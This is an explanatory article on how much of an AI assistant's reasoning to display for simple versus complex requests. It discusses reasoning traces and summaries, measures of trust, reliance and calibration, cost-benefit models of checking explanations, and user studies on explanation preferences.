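# How much of its reasoning an AI assistant should show for simple and complex requests

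## What an assistant can show of its reasoning, and how trust and reliance are measured

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that generate text one small piece (a "token") at a time. Many of these models write out their working before they answer. They restate the request, try an approach, check a figure and sometimes start again. The company that runs the assistant decides whether the user sees all of this working, a summary of it, or only the answer. It can also have the assistant list its planned steps and wait for approval.

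Two separate questions are whether people want to see more of the assistant's reasoning when a request is complex than when it is simple, and whether seeing it helps them accept the assistant's right answers and reject its wrong ones. The answers may well differ, since a person can like an explanation and trust the assistant more for it without getting better at spotting mistakes.

### Two requests at four disclosure levels

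"Convert 12 miles to kilometres" is a simple request, and "plan a weekend in Vienna for under €500 and book it" is a complex one. The disclosure level is how much of the assistant's reasoning or plan the user sees.

| Disclosure level | Converting 12 miles | The weekend in Vienna |
|---|---|---|
| None | "19.3 km" | "Your train and hotel are booked. Total: €400." |
| Summary | "Multiplied 12 by 1.609 and rounded." | "Compared three trains and five hotels. Dropped the cheapest hotel because it is an hour from the centre. Left €100 for meals." |
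| Full | Two or three lines with the conversion factor, the multiplication and the rounding | Several pages with every train and hotel, running totals, a misread date and its correction, and options the assistant dropped and later took up again |
| Only on request | "19.3 km", above a closed panel that the user can open | The booking confirmation, above the same kind of panel |

The choice hardly matters for the conversion, since anyone can read the full version in a few seconds. For the trip, the short version is one line and the full version is several pages. The conversion also needs only a one-line plan, while the trip might have five steps: settle the dates, find trains, shortlist hotels, check the total, and book. If the assistant shows those steps and waits for a reply, the user can rule out night trains before it spends any money.

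Short requests do not always produce short reasoning. OpenAI's developer guide, *Reasoning models*, includes a sample exchange about the capital of France. The answer is six words long, but the summary of the reasoning, which includes a sentence about whether to mention the charm of Paris, is four sentences long.

### Where the displayed text comes from

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the step-by-step text a model produces before its final answer. The model generates each token from the ones before it, so the trace is part of the input for the answer. OpenAI says traces range from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, depending on the problem. According to Anthropic's guide *Thinking*, Claude may skip this stage for a simple request, in which case there is no trace to show at any disclosure level.

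Long traces are hard to read because of their structure as well as their length. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) describes them as non-linear because the model explores several paths and goes back to earlier decisions, so the reader has to work out which claims still depend on which. In the Vienna trace, a hotel price on page one may be for a date that the model corrected on page three.

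A reasoning summary is a shortened rewrite of the trace that the user sees instead of the original. Both Anthropic and OpenAI offer summaries and withhold the raw trace. At Anthropic, the summary is written by a different model from the one that answers the request, and the answering model never sees the summary. Chen and colleagues object that summarizing removes context a reader would need to verify the reasoning. A summary of the main ideas could, for example, omit the misread date.

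A post-hoc explanation is a justification that the model writes after it has produced the answer. If the user asks "why that hotel?", the model generates a reply from a conversation that already contains the choice. The reply may give good reasons for the hotel, but they need not be the ones that led to the choice. A post-hoc explanation and a reasoning summary can look identical on the screen, such as two sentences about price and location, but the summary is based on the reasoning that came before the answer.

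A plan is a list of steps the assistant says it will take, shown before or while it acts. Plans matter most for agents, which are assistants that carry out a series of actions with tools, such as editing files or making bookings. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) points to two things a user can check in a plan: whether the system has understood the request, and whether it will follow the right procedure. The user can check both before there is a finished result.

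Research on reasoning formats also uses "plan" in a narrower sense. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) includes a format called Plan-and-Solve, in which the model writes a plan and then works through it in the same output. The reader sees the plan and the answer together, so they cannot change the plan before the model carries it out.

None of these texts comes with a guarantee of faithfulness, the degree to which displayed reasoning reports what actually determined the answer.

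### Complexity, stakes and verifiability

Task complexity is a matter of how many dependent steps and judgements a request involves. There are ways to put a number on it. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), a comparison of chat-based and graphical decision support in industrial work, scores its tasks with a model that Wood published in 1986. The model has three parts. Component complexity covers the separate acts in a task and the distinct pieces of information they need. Coordinative complexity counts the dependencies between acts. Dynamic complexity covers change over time in how the information relates to the result, as when hotel prices move during the search. For tasks where nothing changes along the way, the score is

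total complexity = component complexity + 2 × coordinative complexity.

The conversion needs two pieces of information, the distance and the conversion factor, and has no dependencies between acts, so it scores 2. A modest version of the Vienna trip needs seven: the user's calendar, the timetable, the fare, the hotel's location, its nightly price, the budget and the traveller's details. It also has five dependencies, because the dates constrain both the train and the hotel, both of those feed into the total, and the total decides whether to book. Its score is therefore 7 + 2 × 5 = 17. The exact figure depends on how finely the task is divided, but 10 of the 17 points come from dependencies.

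Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju (2024) also use trip planning as the task in *Dealing with Uncertainty*, but they define complexity differently, as the amount of information a task involves. They distinguish it from uncertainty, which is how unpredictable the outcome is.

Stakes, meaning how much the user loses if the answer or action is wrong, are separate from complexity. A bank transfer is a simple request, with one amount, one account and one action, but a wrong digit can cost the user the whole sum. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper on handing tasks to AI agents, lists complexity, "criticality" (its word for stakes) and reversibility as separate properties of a task. A user can discard a drafted email but cannot undo sending an email, making a financial trade or deleting a database. Stakes can also differ between requests that need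 the same calculation. Converting a unit takes one multiplication for either a recipe or a drug dose, but a mistake in the dose can do more harm.

Verifiability is how easily the user can check the result. Tomašev and colleagues describe mathematical proofs and formal code verification as easy to check and open-ended research as hard to check. A long piece of code may therefore be complex but still easy to check, if the user has a good set of tests for it. Translating one sentence into a language the user cannot read is a simple task, but the user has no direct way to judge the result.

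The three properties often occur together in real requests, which makes their effects hard to separate. If people in a study ask for more explanation of a "complex" medical question than of a "simple" trivia question, complexity may not be the reason, because the medical question also has higher stakes and is harder to check.

### Trust, reliance and calibration in one example

Trust is a person's attitude towards the assistant, and researchers usually measure it with rating scales ("How much do you trust this system, from 1 to 7?"). Reliance is whether the person accepts, changes or rejects the assistant's output. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of how experiments measure trust and reliance, Raees and Papangelis (2026) argue that the two should be kept separate because a trust rating doesn't show what people do in individual decisions. People also rely on systems for reasons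 other than trust, and Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) mention saving time and reducing workload in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*. For example, a traveller who distrusts the assistant may still book the train it suggests because the fare expires in ten minutes.

Suppose an assistant gives 10 answers, 6 right and 4 wrong, and a user decides which to accept.

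| | Right answers (6) | Wrong answers (4) |
|---|---|---|
| User accepts | 5 | 3 |
| User rejects | 1 | 1 |

Suppose an assistant gives a user ten answers, six right and four wrong, and the user accepts five of the right ones and three of the wrong ones. Overreliance is accepting wrong output, and the user's rate is 3/4, or 75%. Underreliance is rejecting right output, and the user's rate is 1/6, or about 17%. The user judged six of the ten answers correctly, or 60%. Accepting all ten without reading them would also have scored 60%, because the user rejected one right answer along with one wrong one.

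The overall acceptance rate, 8 out of 10, doesn't show most of this. A user with the same rate could have accepted all 6 right answers and 2 wrong ones, judging 80% of the answers correctly, or all 4 wrong answers and 4 right ones, judging 40% correctly. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives a similar example, in which an AI is right two times in three and a person follows it two times in three. The person's final decisions can be right anywhere from 33.3% to 100% of the time, depending on which recommendations they follow.

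Calibration is the match between a person's confidence or reliance and how often the output is right. A user who accepts 80% of answers from an assistant that is right 60% of the time relies on it too much. Lowering the acceptance rate to 60% would not be enough, because the user also has to accept the right answers. Someone who accepted six out of ten answers at random would, on average, judge only 52% of them correctly, compared with 60% for someone who accepted everything. One measure Ibrahim and colleagues propose is a calibration curve, which plots how often people rely on the output against how often it is correct. If the assistant gets nearly all unit conversions right but only half of its hotel descriptions, a well-calibrated user accepts a much larger share of the conversions.

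Now the company has the same assistant show a numbered list of reasoning steps above each answer, with a tick beside each step. The user finds the list reassuring and raises the trust rating from 4 to 6 out of 7. But the list looks equally tidy above right and wrong answers, and the user accepts the same eight answers as before. Overreliance is still 75%, underreliance 17% and correct judgements 60%. A study that measured only trust would show an improvement. Suppose instead that the list exposed two of the errors and the user rejected those answers as well. Overreliance would drop to 25% and correct judgements would rise to 80%, but the trust rating might easily fall because the user would have seen the assistant's mistakes.

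The percentages also depend on how they are calculated. What Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view divides accepted errors by all errors. Many experiments instead ask people for their own answer first, then show the AI's answer and let them revise. Suppose the user did this and disagreed with the assistant four times. The assistant was right in two of these cases and wrong in the other two, and in each pair the user switched once and held out once. In two more cases the assistant was wrong, but the user had already made the same mistake. One formula in the review counts only right answers that people abandoned because of the AI, and divides by all initial disagreements. By that formula, overreliance is 1/4, or 25%, although the user has done what the table shows. Rates from different studies are comparable only if the studies used the same definition.

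People also do more with a chat assistant's answer than accept or reject it. The traveller may keep the train, change the hotel and ask three more questions, and there is no single correct plan for a weekend in Vienna to compare those choices with. For such cases, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring how much of the output people keep, or whether they reached their goal.

### What each kind of evidence can show

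Researchers can use theory to predict when an explanation should be worth the effort of reading, then test those predictions in experiments. Interviews and surveys record what people say they want, which is the most direct evidence of preference but weak evidence of behaviour. Controlled experiments can establish cause. If researchers randomly assign people to different displays and reliance differs, the display is the likely reason. Some experimenters also plant errors. Lim and colleagues put a single known mistake into otherwise correct reasoning, because naturally occurring mistakes are hard to keep comparable across formats. Researchers can then count how often readers find the mistake and how often they report an error in reasoning that contains none (a false alarm).

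Studies of agents add time pressure, since a user has to catch a wrong booking, for example, before it goes through. These studies are relevant to oversight, a person's ability to notice and correct an assistant's mistakes in time. Measurements of the models themselves do not require users. They test whether the displayed reasoning reflects what produced the answer, but not how a reader would interpret it.

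Records of assistants in use show people making their own requests, with their own reasons to care about the result. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, sort each user's next message into accepting, checking ("What is your source?") and challenging ("That's wrong, it's Monday"). Such records show what users visibly do in ordinary conditions, but not whether they privately trust the answer or what they go on to decide. A user who looked the answer up elsewhere without saying so can appear to have accepted it.

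## Why the useful amount of explanation should depend on the task

Reading an explanation takes time and often does little for the reader when the answer is right, so people who skip explanations may be making a sensible choice. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) builds a theory on this idea and tests it with mazes.

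In earlier experiments, people who saw an AI's explanations accepted its wrong answers at least as often as people who saw only the answers. This disappointed researchers, who had hoped that explanations would expose the AI's mistakes. Some blamed cognitive biases. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that overreliance is partly a strategic choice, so it should fall when checking takes less effort or when a right answer becomes more valuable.

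### Weighing the cost of checking

A person who receives an AI's answer can accept it with almost no effort, solve the problem alone, or check the answer, perhaps with the help of an explanation. According to the theory, people weigh the benefits of each option, such as a correct answer, a payment, or professional pride, against the time and mental effort it requires. They do this largely without noticing and choose the option that seems best overall.

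An explanation affects whether people check an AI's answer, accept it unchecked or solve the problem themselves only if it changes the effort or benefit of one of those options. If a problem takes two minutes to solve and the explanation takes two minutes to check, the explanation saves no time, and a busy person will probably just accept the answer. If the problem takes twenty minutes and the explanation still takes two, checking is much faster than solving and much safer than accepting the answer blindly. Vasconcelos and colleagues suspect that many earlier experiments found no benefit from explanations because checking them took about as much effort as solving the problem. In one of these experiments, people estimated the calories in a photographed meal, and checking the AI's estimate for each ingredient was about as much work as estimating the whole plate.

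*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) states part of this as a formal rule. A person accepts the AI's answer whenever the extra accuracy from solving the problem alone is worth less to them than the effort. Suppose a right answer earns $1, and the person would be right 90% of the time and the AI 80%. Working alone then adds 10 cents on average, so someone who would pay 15 cents to avoid the effort will accept the AI's answer, even though they know they would be right more often on their own.

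### The maze experiments

Vasconcelos and colleagues showed online participants a maze with four exits and asked which one a path from the start would reach. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right in 80% of the mazes, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot tests. The mazes were easy (10 × 10 cells), medium (25 × 25) or hard (50 × 50). After practising with feedback, participants worked without it on 30 easy and medium mazes, six of which had wrong suggestions, or on 15 hard ones.

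Some participants saw only the suggested exit. A second group also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze, and a third saw the path described in words beside it ("left, up, right"). Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so someone with the highlighted line could check the suggestion by following the line to see whether it crossed a wall, without solving the maze.

The five studies involved 731 people in total, though some people took part in more than one. The figures in brackets below are estimated differences with 95% credible intervals, measured on the statistical model's scale, not in percentage points. An interval that excludes zero indicates a reliable difference.

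| What the researchers varied | People | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion alone or with a highlighted path | 340 | No reliable difference in overreliance in easy mazes (0.16; −1.68 to 2.17) or medium mazes (0.92; −0.31 to 2.08). Less overreliance with highlights in hard mazes (1.74; 0.89 to 2.76) |
| Highlighted or written path | 340, of whom 170 were new | Less overreliance with highlights in medium mazes (1.63; 0.56 to 2.78) and hard mazes (1.63; 0.69 to 2.57) |
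| How visible the AI's mistake was, in hard mazes | 286, of whom 31 were new | No overreliance among the 15 people who saw the most visible version |
| Bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents per correct hard maze | 114 | Less overreliance with the larger bonus (0.93; 0.41 to 1.46) |
| Pay that people would give up to get an explanation | 76 | About 17 credits more in medium than in easy mazes, and 19 more for highlights than for written paths |

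The written path contained the same information as the highlighted one, but people who saw it accepted wrong suggestions as often as people who saw no explanation. They had to translate each word into a step on the maze, which took about as much effort as solving the maze themselves. In this task, how often people accepted wrong suggestions depended on the effort of checking rather than the amount of information.

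In the most visible version, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall. The result is some evidence that people reject a suggestion once they can see that it is wrong, but fifteen people are too few to conclude that good design can eliminate overreliance.

The last study measured how much people valued an explanation. Participants could earn 100 credits for solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion, or fewer credits, starting at 50, for solving it with the path highlighted as well. The study adjusted the second offer after each choice until the participant was close to indifferent between the two. People gave up more credits for the highlighted path in medium mazes than in easy ones, even though highlights had not reliably reduced overreliance in medium mazes. They may have given up the credits to save effort. The fact that people want an explanation more on a harder task therefore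 does not prove that it prevents more mistakes there.

There are good reasons not to apply these results directly to AI assistants. Every wrong suggestion in the mazes came with an explanation that exposed the mistake, but a language model's reasoning trace may not expose its mistakes. The stakes were also low, and some participants enjoyed the puzzles. The researchers had first used a different task, answering questions about Wikipedia passages of one or five paragraphs, and stopped two studies early because they saw no large effect. They think five paragraphs were not really harder than one, since many participants said they had skimmed for key words. That is plausible, but the support for the theory still comes from a task they chose after not finding the effect with another one.

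### A worked example

The trade-off is easier to see with numbers. Those below are an illustration, not measurements. Suppose the user would otherwise accept the answer unread. Reading the explanation pays when

(chance of error) × (chance of spotting it) × (loss in minutes) > reading time in minutes.

Suppose an assistant has a 1% chance of making an error when converting 12 miles to kilometres, a user who reads the working has a 90% chance of spotting an error, and a wrong answer wastes 10 minutes. Reading the working then saves 0.01 × 0.9 × 10 = 0.09 minutes on average, or about five seconds. If it takes half a minute to read, the user should skip it.

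Suppose the plan for the weekend in Vienna has a 20% chance of containing an error, a user who reads the explanation has a 60% chance of spotting it, and missing it would mean 120 minutes of rebooking and phone calls. Reading the explanation then saves an average of 0.2 × 0.6 × 120 = 14.4 minutes.

| Display | Average saving (minutes) | Reading time (minutes) | Net gain (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
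| Conversion, full working | 0.09 | 0.5 | −0.41 |
| Vienna, summary | 14.4 | 5 | 9.4 |
| Vienna, full trace | 14.4 | 20 | −5.6 |
| Vienna, full trace, reader spots every error | 24 | 20 | 4 |

Only the summary is worth reading. Even a perfect reader would gain only 4 minutes from the full trace, less than half of what an ordinary reader gains from the summary. This assumes the summary includes what the reader needs to spot the error, such as the misread date.

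Checking an assistant's reasoning becomes more valuable as a request takes more steps. If each step independently has a 1% chance of going wrong and the assistant never corrects itself, a request with one step fails 1% of the time and a request with 22 steps fails about 20% of the time. But more steps also make the reasoning trace longer and a mistake harder to find, so the effort of checking may grow faster than the benefit.

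Checking an answer can be worthwhile even for a simple request if a mistake would be serious. If the conversion is for a drug dose and a mistake would be as bad as losing 1,000 minutes, reading the explanation saves 0.01 × 0.9 × 1,000 = 9 minutes on average, far more than the half minute it takes.

The calculation so far leaves out the time that readers waste on false alarms. The average cost is

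(chance that the answer is right) × (chance of a false alarm) × (minutes wasted).

For the trip, if readers raise a false alarm on 20% of correct plans and lose 30 minutes each time, they lose 0.8 × 0.2 × 30 = 4.8 minutes on average, which reduces the summary's net gain from 9.4 to 4.6 minutes. At a false-alarm rate of 40%, the average loss is 9.6 minutes and the summary is no longer worth reading. For the conversion, a false-alarm rate of 2%, with 5 minutes lost each time, wastes 0.099 minutes on average. That is more than the 0.09 minutes that reading saves, so the user would do better to ignore the working even if reading it took no time.

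### Explanations that let people verify the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a person's decision only to the extent that it helps them verify the AI's answer, and that describing how the AI reached the answer is usually not enough.

They compare useful explanations to solutions of NP-complete problems, a class of computing problems that seem very slow to solve but whose solutions are quick to check. One example is colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points match. Finding a valid colouring may take an enormous search, but anyone can check a finished one by looking at each connection once. A highlighted path through a maze is similarly easy to check.

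The same kind of explanation can be enough to check one answer but not another. If someone asks where Albert Einstein was born and the AI highlights "Ulm" in a trusted encyclopedia, the reader can confirm the answer from the highlight alone. If someone asks whether a film review is positive, the AI may highlight an enthusiastic opening sentence. Even if that sentence led the AI to its verdict, the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible, so the reader has to read the rest of the review to check.

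For a single decision, Fok and Weld consider faithfulness less important than verifiability. A mathematician might guess a result by intuition and prove it afterwards. The proof doesn't show how the mathematician found the result, but others can use it to check the result. By the same argument, a post-hoc explanation with a link to the current train fare could help a traveller more than a perfectly faithful trace that takes twenty minutes to read. Fok and Weld accept, however, that faithful explanations may help people learn over time what an AI is good at.

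As evidence for their theory, Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments and mark whether the explanation enabled verification and whether the person and the AI together did better than either alone. The explanation enabled verification in five cases, and the pair did better in all five. In 21 of the other 24, the pair did not do better. In the remaining three it did, but people did just as well when they saw the AI's answer and its confidence without an explanation. The theory fits these past results, but this is weaker evidence than a successful prediction, because Fok and Weld assigned the labels themselves after the results were known and one of the five successes is the maze study.

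Readers can often verify only part of an answer. If a suggested route through a maze crosses a wall, the reader knows that the route is wrong, but not whether the maze has a solution. Fok and Weld also imagine a maze with three exits in which the AI has to name the nearest. They expect that showing only the path to the chosen exit would not help much, but that showing the paths to all three would, because the reader could compare them. Similarly, two sentences praising one hotel don't show that it is the best of five, but a table with the price and location of each lets the traveller compare them.

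They give two reasons why people misjudge answers even after reading the explanation. An AI can make a mistake for a reason that sounds credible, so the reader misses it. It can also reach the right answer by bad reasoning, so the reader rejects the answer. In the formula above, the first problem lowers the chance of spotting an error and the second raises the chance of a false alarm.

Users also need to be able to correct the mistakes they spot. In another of their examples, Avery and Blake can always tell whether an AI is right, but it is right only 10% of the time. They accept its right answers and solve the other problems themselves. Avery, who is 80% accurate alone, gets 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% right. Blake, who is 50% accurate alone, gets 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55%. Similarly, an explanation that exposes a bug in a program is less useful to someone who can't fix it.

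More recent work on AI suggestions is consistent with this. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that AI hints improved people's judgements when they made checking easy, for example by narrowing a long text to one specific hypothesis. But on tedious questions, a wrong suggestion could lead people to skip careful work that would have given them the right answer.

### Earlier experiments on the amount of explanation

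Research on how much a system should explain long predates chat assistants. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (2013), Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues gave 17 people song recommendations with explanations on paper. They separately varied how much of the system the explanation covered (completeness) and how accurately it described each part (soundness). People with the most complete and accurate explanations got three of the four best scores for understanding the system, although the researchers had expected a medium version to work best and the fullest one to overwhelm people.

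One group received complete but simplified explanations, which described the choice of songs with a much simpler rule than the system used. The three people who trusted their explanations least were all in this group. People who received accurate but incomplete explanations showed some of the poorest understanding.

The participants in this study had little reason to skip the explanations, because they had set aside up to two hours and a researcher asked them after each song why the system had chosen it. The study measured understanding and trust, but did not test whether anyone rejected bad recommendations. Its results, which seem to favour long explanations, show what people can learn from a full explanation if they read it.

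Kizilcec's *How Much Information?* (2016) studied people with more at stake. In an online course, 103 learners had an essay graded by other learners, and an algorithm adjusted the grades for harsh and lenient graders. One group saw little more than the final grade. A second group also read how the adjustment worked, and a third saw the individual grades as well. The table gives average trust in the grading on a scale from 0 to 6.

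| Information with the grade | Grade clearly lower than expected | Grade about as expected |
|---|---|---|
| Final grade only | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Plus how the adjustment worked | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Plus the individual grades | 2.77 | 3.89 |

Explaining the method kept up trust among disappointed learners, but adding the individual grades undid the effect. Among learners who got about what they expected, the amount of information made no clear difference. Kizilcec suggests that an unpleasant surprise makes people look closely at an explanation they would otherwise ignore. This fits the cost-benefit account, since users have reason to think a surprising answer is wrong. But the study measured only trust, and the third group's lower trust may have been justified if the individual grades looked inconsistent.

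*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) measured how accurately people made decisions with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), a test of logical reasoning. On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw an explanation were right 88% of the time. Adding explanations produced no significant gain on the other two tasks either.

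The small change in the total combined two opposite effects. For beer reviews and the LSAT, explanations of the AI's answers made people agree with it more whether it was right or wrong, so they were more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong. For book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy on the AI's mistakes by 5%, perhaps because most people could recognize those mistakes anyway.

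The LSAT result suggests that explanations don't always help more on harder tasks. The LSAT questions took about a minute each, compared with 17 seconds for a review, but explanations didn't help more with them. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that the reviews were too easy for explanations to matter and that the LSAT explanations were too hard to follow. Both suggestions fit their theory, but they made them after seeing the results.

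Bansal and colleagues also tried adjusting the amount of explanation to the AI's confidence. People always saw an explanation for the AI's preferred answer, and when the AI was unsure, they also saw one for the runner-up. They agreed with the AI less often in the unsure cases, as intended, but their final accuracy did not improve significantly. They still had to find the right answer after rejecting the AI's, and they did not see the second explanation when the AI was confident but wrong. People nevertheless liked the adjusted explanations when experts had written them. On beer reviews, 70% of those who saw them called the AI's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence.

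### Unknown error rates and persuasive displays

Unlike the user in the worked example, real users don't know beforehand that an answer has a 20% chance of being wrong. A traveller who believes the chance is 5% will expect the Vienna summary to save 0.05 × 0.6 × 120 = 3.6 minutes. They will skip the 5-minute read, although it would have saved 14.4 minutes on average.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Smyth and colleagues, 2024) found that users thought language models' answers were more accurate than they were, and that longer explanations raised users' confidence even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. People also use a model's performance on one question to guess how it will do on another. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) includes survey answers in which people explain such guesses, such as "This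 question is just math, it should know".

Experience may not correct a user's mistaken beliefs about how reliable an AI is. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) describes a simulation in which users can solve a task alone, accept the AI's answer or verify it. They learn how reliable the AI is only when they verify, and the feedback from unverified use tends to make it look better than it is. A user who starts out too trusting therefore checks less and has fewer chances to discover the mistake.

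One partial remedy is to tell users the model's confidence in its answer. Smyth and colleagues changed the wording of explanations to match the model's internal confidence, and users became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which signs of uncertainty helped people notice unreliable advice or reduced overreliance. The Bansal experiment shows the limit of this approach, since a confidence score does not help when the model gives a wrong answer high confidence.

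A display can also persuade people who never check it. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people judged AI answers about documents. Those who received a language model's explanation relied on the AI and trusted it more than those who had only the source document. The researchers suggest that people preferred to accept the easy answer when it was hard to validate. *VArify* (2026) cites a study in which even experts on knowledge graphs, a way of storing linked facts, could place too much trust in wrong answers that came with helpful-looking diagrams.

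The formula needs a correction because an explanation can persuade users to accept mistakes they would otherwise have caught. A user given no explanation may still notice some errors, perhaps because a hotel price looks too low, so the formula should use the change in the chance of spotting an error. If a traveller would catch 30% of mistakes unaided and a polished summary lowers that to 20%, the traveller loses an average of 0.2 × 0.1 × 120 = 2.4 minutes, in addition to the time spent reading the summary. The maze tasks showed no sign of this effect, since written paths did not lead people to accept more wrong suggestions than no explanation did. But the researchers had deliberately removed features that build trust, such as a name for the AI, and companies selling assistants have no reason to do the same.

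There is also evidence that difficulty can have the opposite effect. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* cites a 2024 paper, *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, whose subtitle reports that explanations reduced overreliance for easy decisions but not for hard ones. The two findings may be compatible. A larger maze is harder to solve, but everyone still knows that a path can't go through a wall. In many other tasks, a person needs the same knowledge to check the explanation as to solve the problem. Few studies could settle the matter because, as Raees and Papangelis note, researchers often leave out task difficulty when they measure reliance.

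### What to show for a complex request

If the cost-benefit account is right, a more complex request calls for an explanation that is easier to check, but not necessarily longer. For the Vienna trip, the assistant could show the dates next to the traveller's calendar, the fare with a link to the railway's page, the five hotels in a table, and the total next to the budget. The traveller could check all of that in a minute or two. The full trace contains more information, but the traveller would have to find these facts among abandoned options and corrected mistakes.

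For a unit conversion, the answer alone is enough unless the stakes are high. For a bank transfer, the assistant needs to show only the amount and the recipient's account, since the user can check those. Some complex requests leave the user little to check. If the user asks which of two job offers to take, the assistant can list salaries and commuting times, but the recommendation depends on a judgement that no explanation can prove correct. More reasoning might make the answer more persuasive without making it easier to check.

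When a longer explanation is useful, how it is presented may matter. *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* compares short and detailed explanations of the data behind an AI system. People who could open the details step by step took in much more than people who read summaries, but reported a similar mental load. Showing all the details at once did not consistently lead to better critiques of the system than showing a summary. Participants still preferred the summaries because they felt more comfortable to use.

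## What people say they want for simple and complex requests

In interviews and surveys, people often say they want more explanation for complex requests than for simple ones. However, they tend to have in mind complex requests where a mistake would also be serious. Where it's possible to separate the two, how serious a mistake would be seems to matter more than the number of steps. People also want more explanation when a result surprises them or when they don't yet know the system well.

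### Questions with one answer and open questions

Juneja, Zhang and colleagues (2024) interviewed 12 people in the United States for *Dissecting users' needs for search result explanations*. The interviews took place in September 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT. All the participants used search engines daily, and none had a background in computing. Earlier researchers had mostly studied how to explain search results, and Juneja and colleagues wanted to know whether people needed the explanations at all. An explanation could be a note on why a page ranked first or why the search engine left another page out, but not a reasoning trace, since search engines did not produce one.

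Before the interviews, participants gave examples from their own search histories for six kinds of search and rated how helpful an explanation would be for each.

| Kind of search | Example | People who chose "very helpful" (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| A question with one clear answer | The date of an election | 2 |
| An open-ended question | Date ideas in Philadelphia | 7 |
| Learning about a topic | Platelet disorders | 9 |
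| Advice or instructions | How to bake a chocolate cake | 7 |
| Finding a product or service | Where to buy a kayak | 6 |
| A list of websites to choose from | Top US universities | 5 |

The other ten people said an explanation would not be helpful for questions with one clear answer. One thought it would clutter the page, and another assumed that Google's top results would be correct anyway. For the other kinds of search, participants wanted a short explanation and hoped it would help them judge which sources to trust, choose which pages to open and improve their queries.

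The ratings suggest that people want more explanation for open questions, which usually take more judgement to answer. But the searches in the table also differ in other ways. An election date, for example, is easy to check, and there is little to explain about it. One participant's examples suggest that the stakes matter too. This person would want to know why the search engine had chosen a page about blood pressure, but wouldn't care how it had chosen a cake recipe. Complexity is unlikely to be the reason, because both are requests for advice and baking a cake can easily take as many steps as following advice on blood pressure.

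In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight people aged 16 to 29 about ways for an AI chatbot to show how confident it is. Several distinguished between simple and complex questions. One 17-year-old said that the label "high confidence" would be enough for a simple question, but that a percentage would be better for an in-depth question with many aspects. But the example on the screen was about a medication's side effects, and this person also wanted the percentage because the question concerned health. A confidence score is also much shorter than a reasoning trace, so the remark doesn't show that this person would want to read several pages of reasoning.

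In *Interactive Reasoning*, Pang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked about reasoning traces directly. They built a prototype called Hippo, which arranges the reasoning trace of the language model DeepSeek-R1 as a tree of topics. Users can add, rewrite or delete branches before the model gives its final answer. Hippo also pauses when the model is missing information about the user, such as their budget for a holiday.

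Sixteen people used Hippo for one everyday dilemma and an ordinary editable trace for another. The dilemmas were whether to take over the finances of parents with cognitive decline against their wishes, and whether to confront a friend who keeps eating your food. Participants said Hippo's tree was more valuable for analytical questions than for creative tasks or simple factual questions.

That is the most direct statement about complexity and displayed reasoning in these interviews, but it is weak evidence. Pang and colleagues report it in one sentence of their discussion, and the main study included no simple factual task for comparison, so participants had to rely on imagination or earlier experience with other assistants. They were also judging reasoning arranged as a tree, and someone who finds a tree excessive for a simple question may still want a one-line summary.

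### When a mistake would be costly

There is more evidence that people want explanations for high-stakes requests. In May 2025, Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 US adults who used AI at least once a month. For each of ten topics, they asked how important it would be to know when a chatbot was not confident in its answer. The share who considered it important was 79% for health, 77% for legal matters and 72% for financial planning, but only 59% for everyday information needs and 42% for role-play and games.

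Everyday information needs, for which the survey gave recipe ideas and trip planning as examples, were near the bottom of the list. Yet planning a trip can take far more steps than answering a question about one medicine. The comparison is rough, because respondents rated whole topics and some may have been thinking of recipes, but it fits the view that people judge by what they could lose. In the same survey, 39% said an important or high-stakes subject was one of their reasons for double-checking an answer.

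Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, asked 150 people in the United States whether they would prefer an AI that reasons as people do. The survey described three imaginary systems:

- A "Process-Hidden AI" cannot accurately tell the user how it reached its output.
- A "Machine-Reasoning AI" accurately explains its reasoning, which can feel foreign and is very different from the user's own.
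- A "Human-Reasoning AI" accurately explains its reasoning, which mirrors "how a thoughtful, informed person would approach the problem".

For the first question, people had to assume that the three systems were equally accurate and say whether they could "imagine any scenarios" in which they would prefer the Human-Reasoning AI. About 87% said yes, which was easy to do because one scenario was enough. The descriptions also favour one answer, because "thoughtful" and "informed" sound better than "foreign". Someone who only wanted an accurate explanation could get it from either of the last two systems, but would probably choose the one with the more flattering description.

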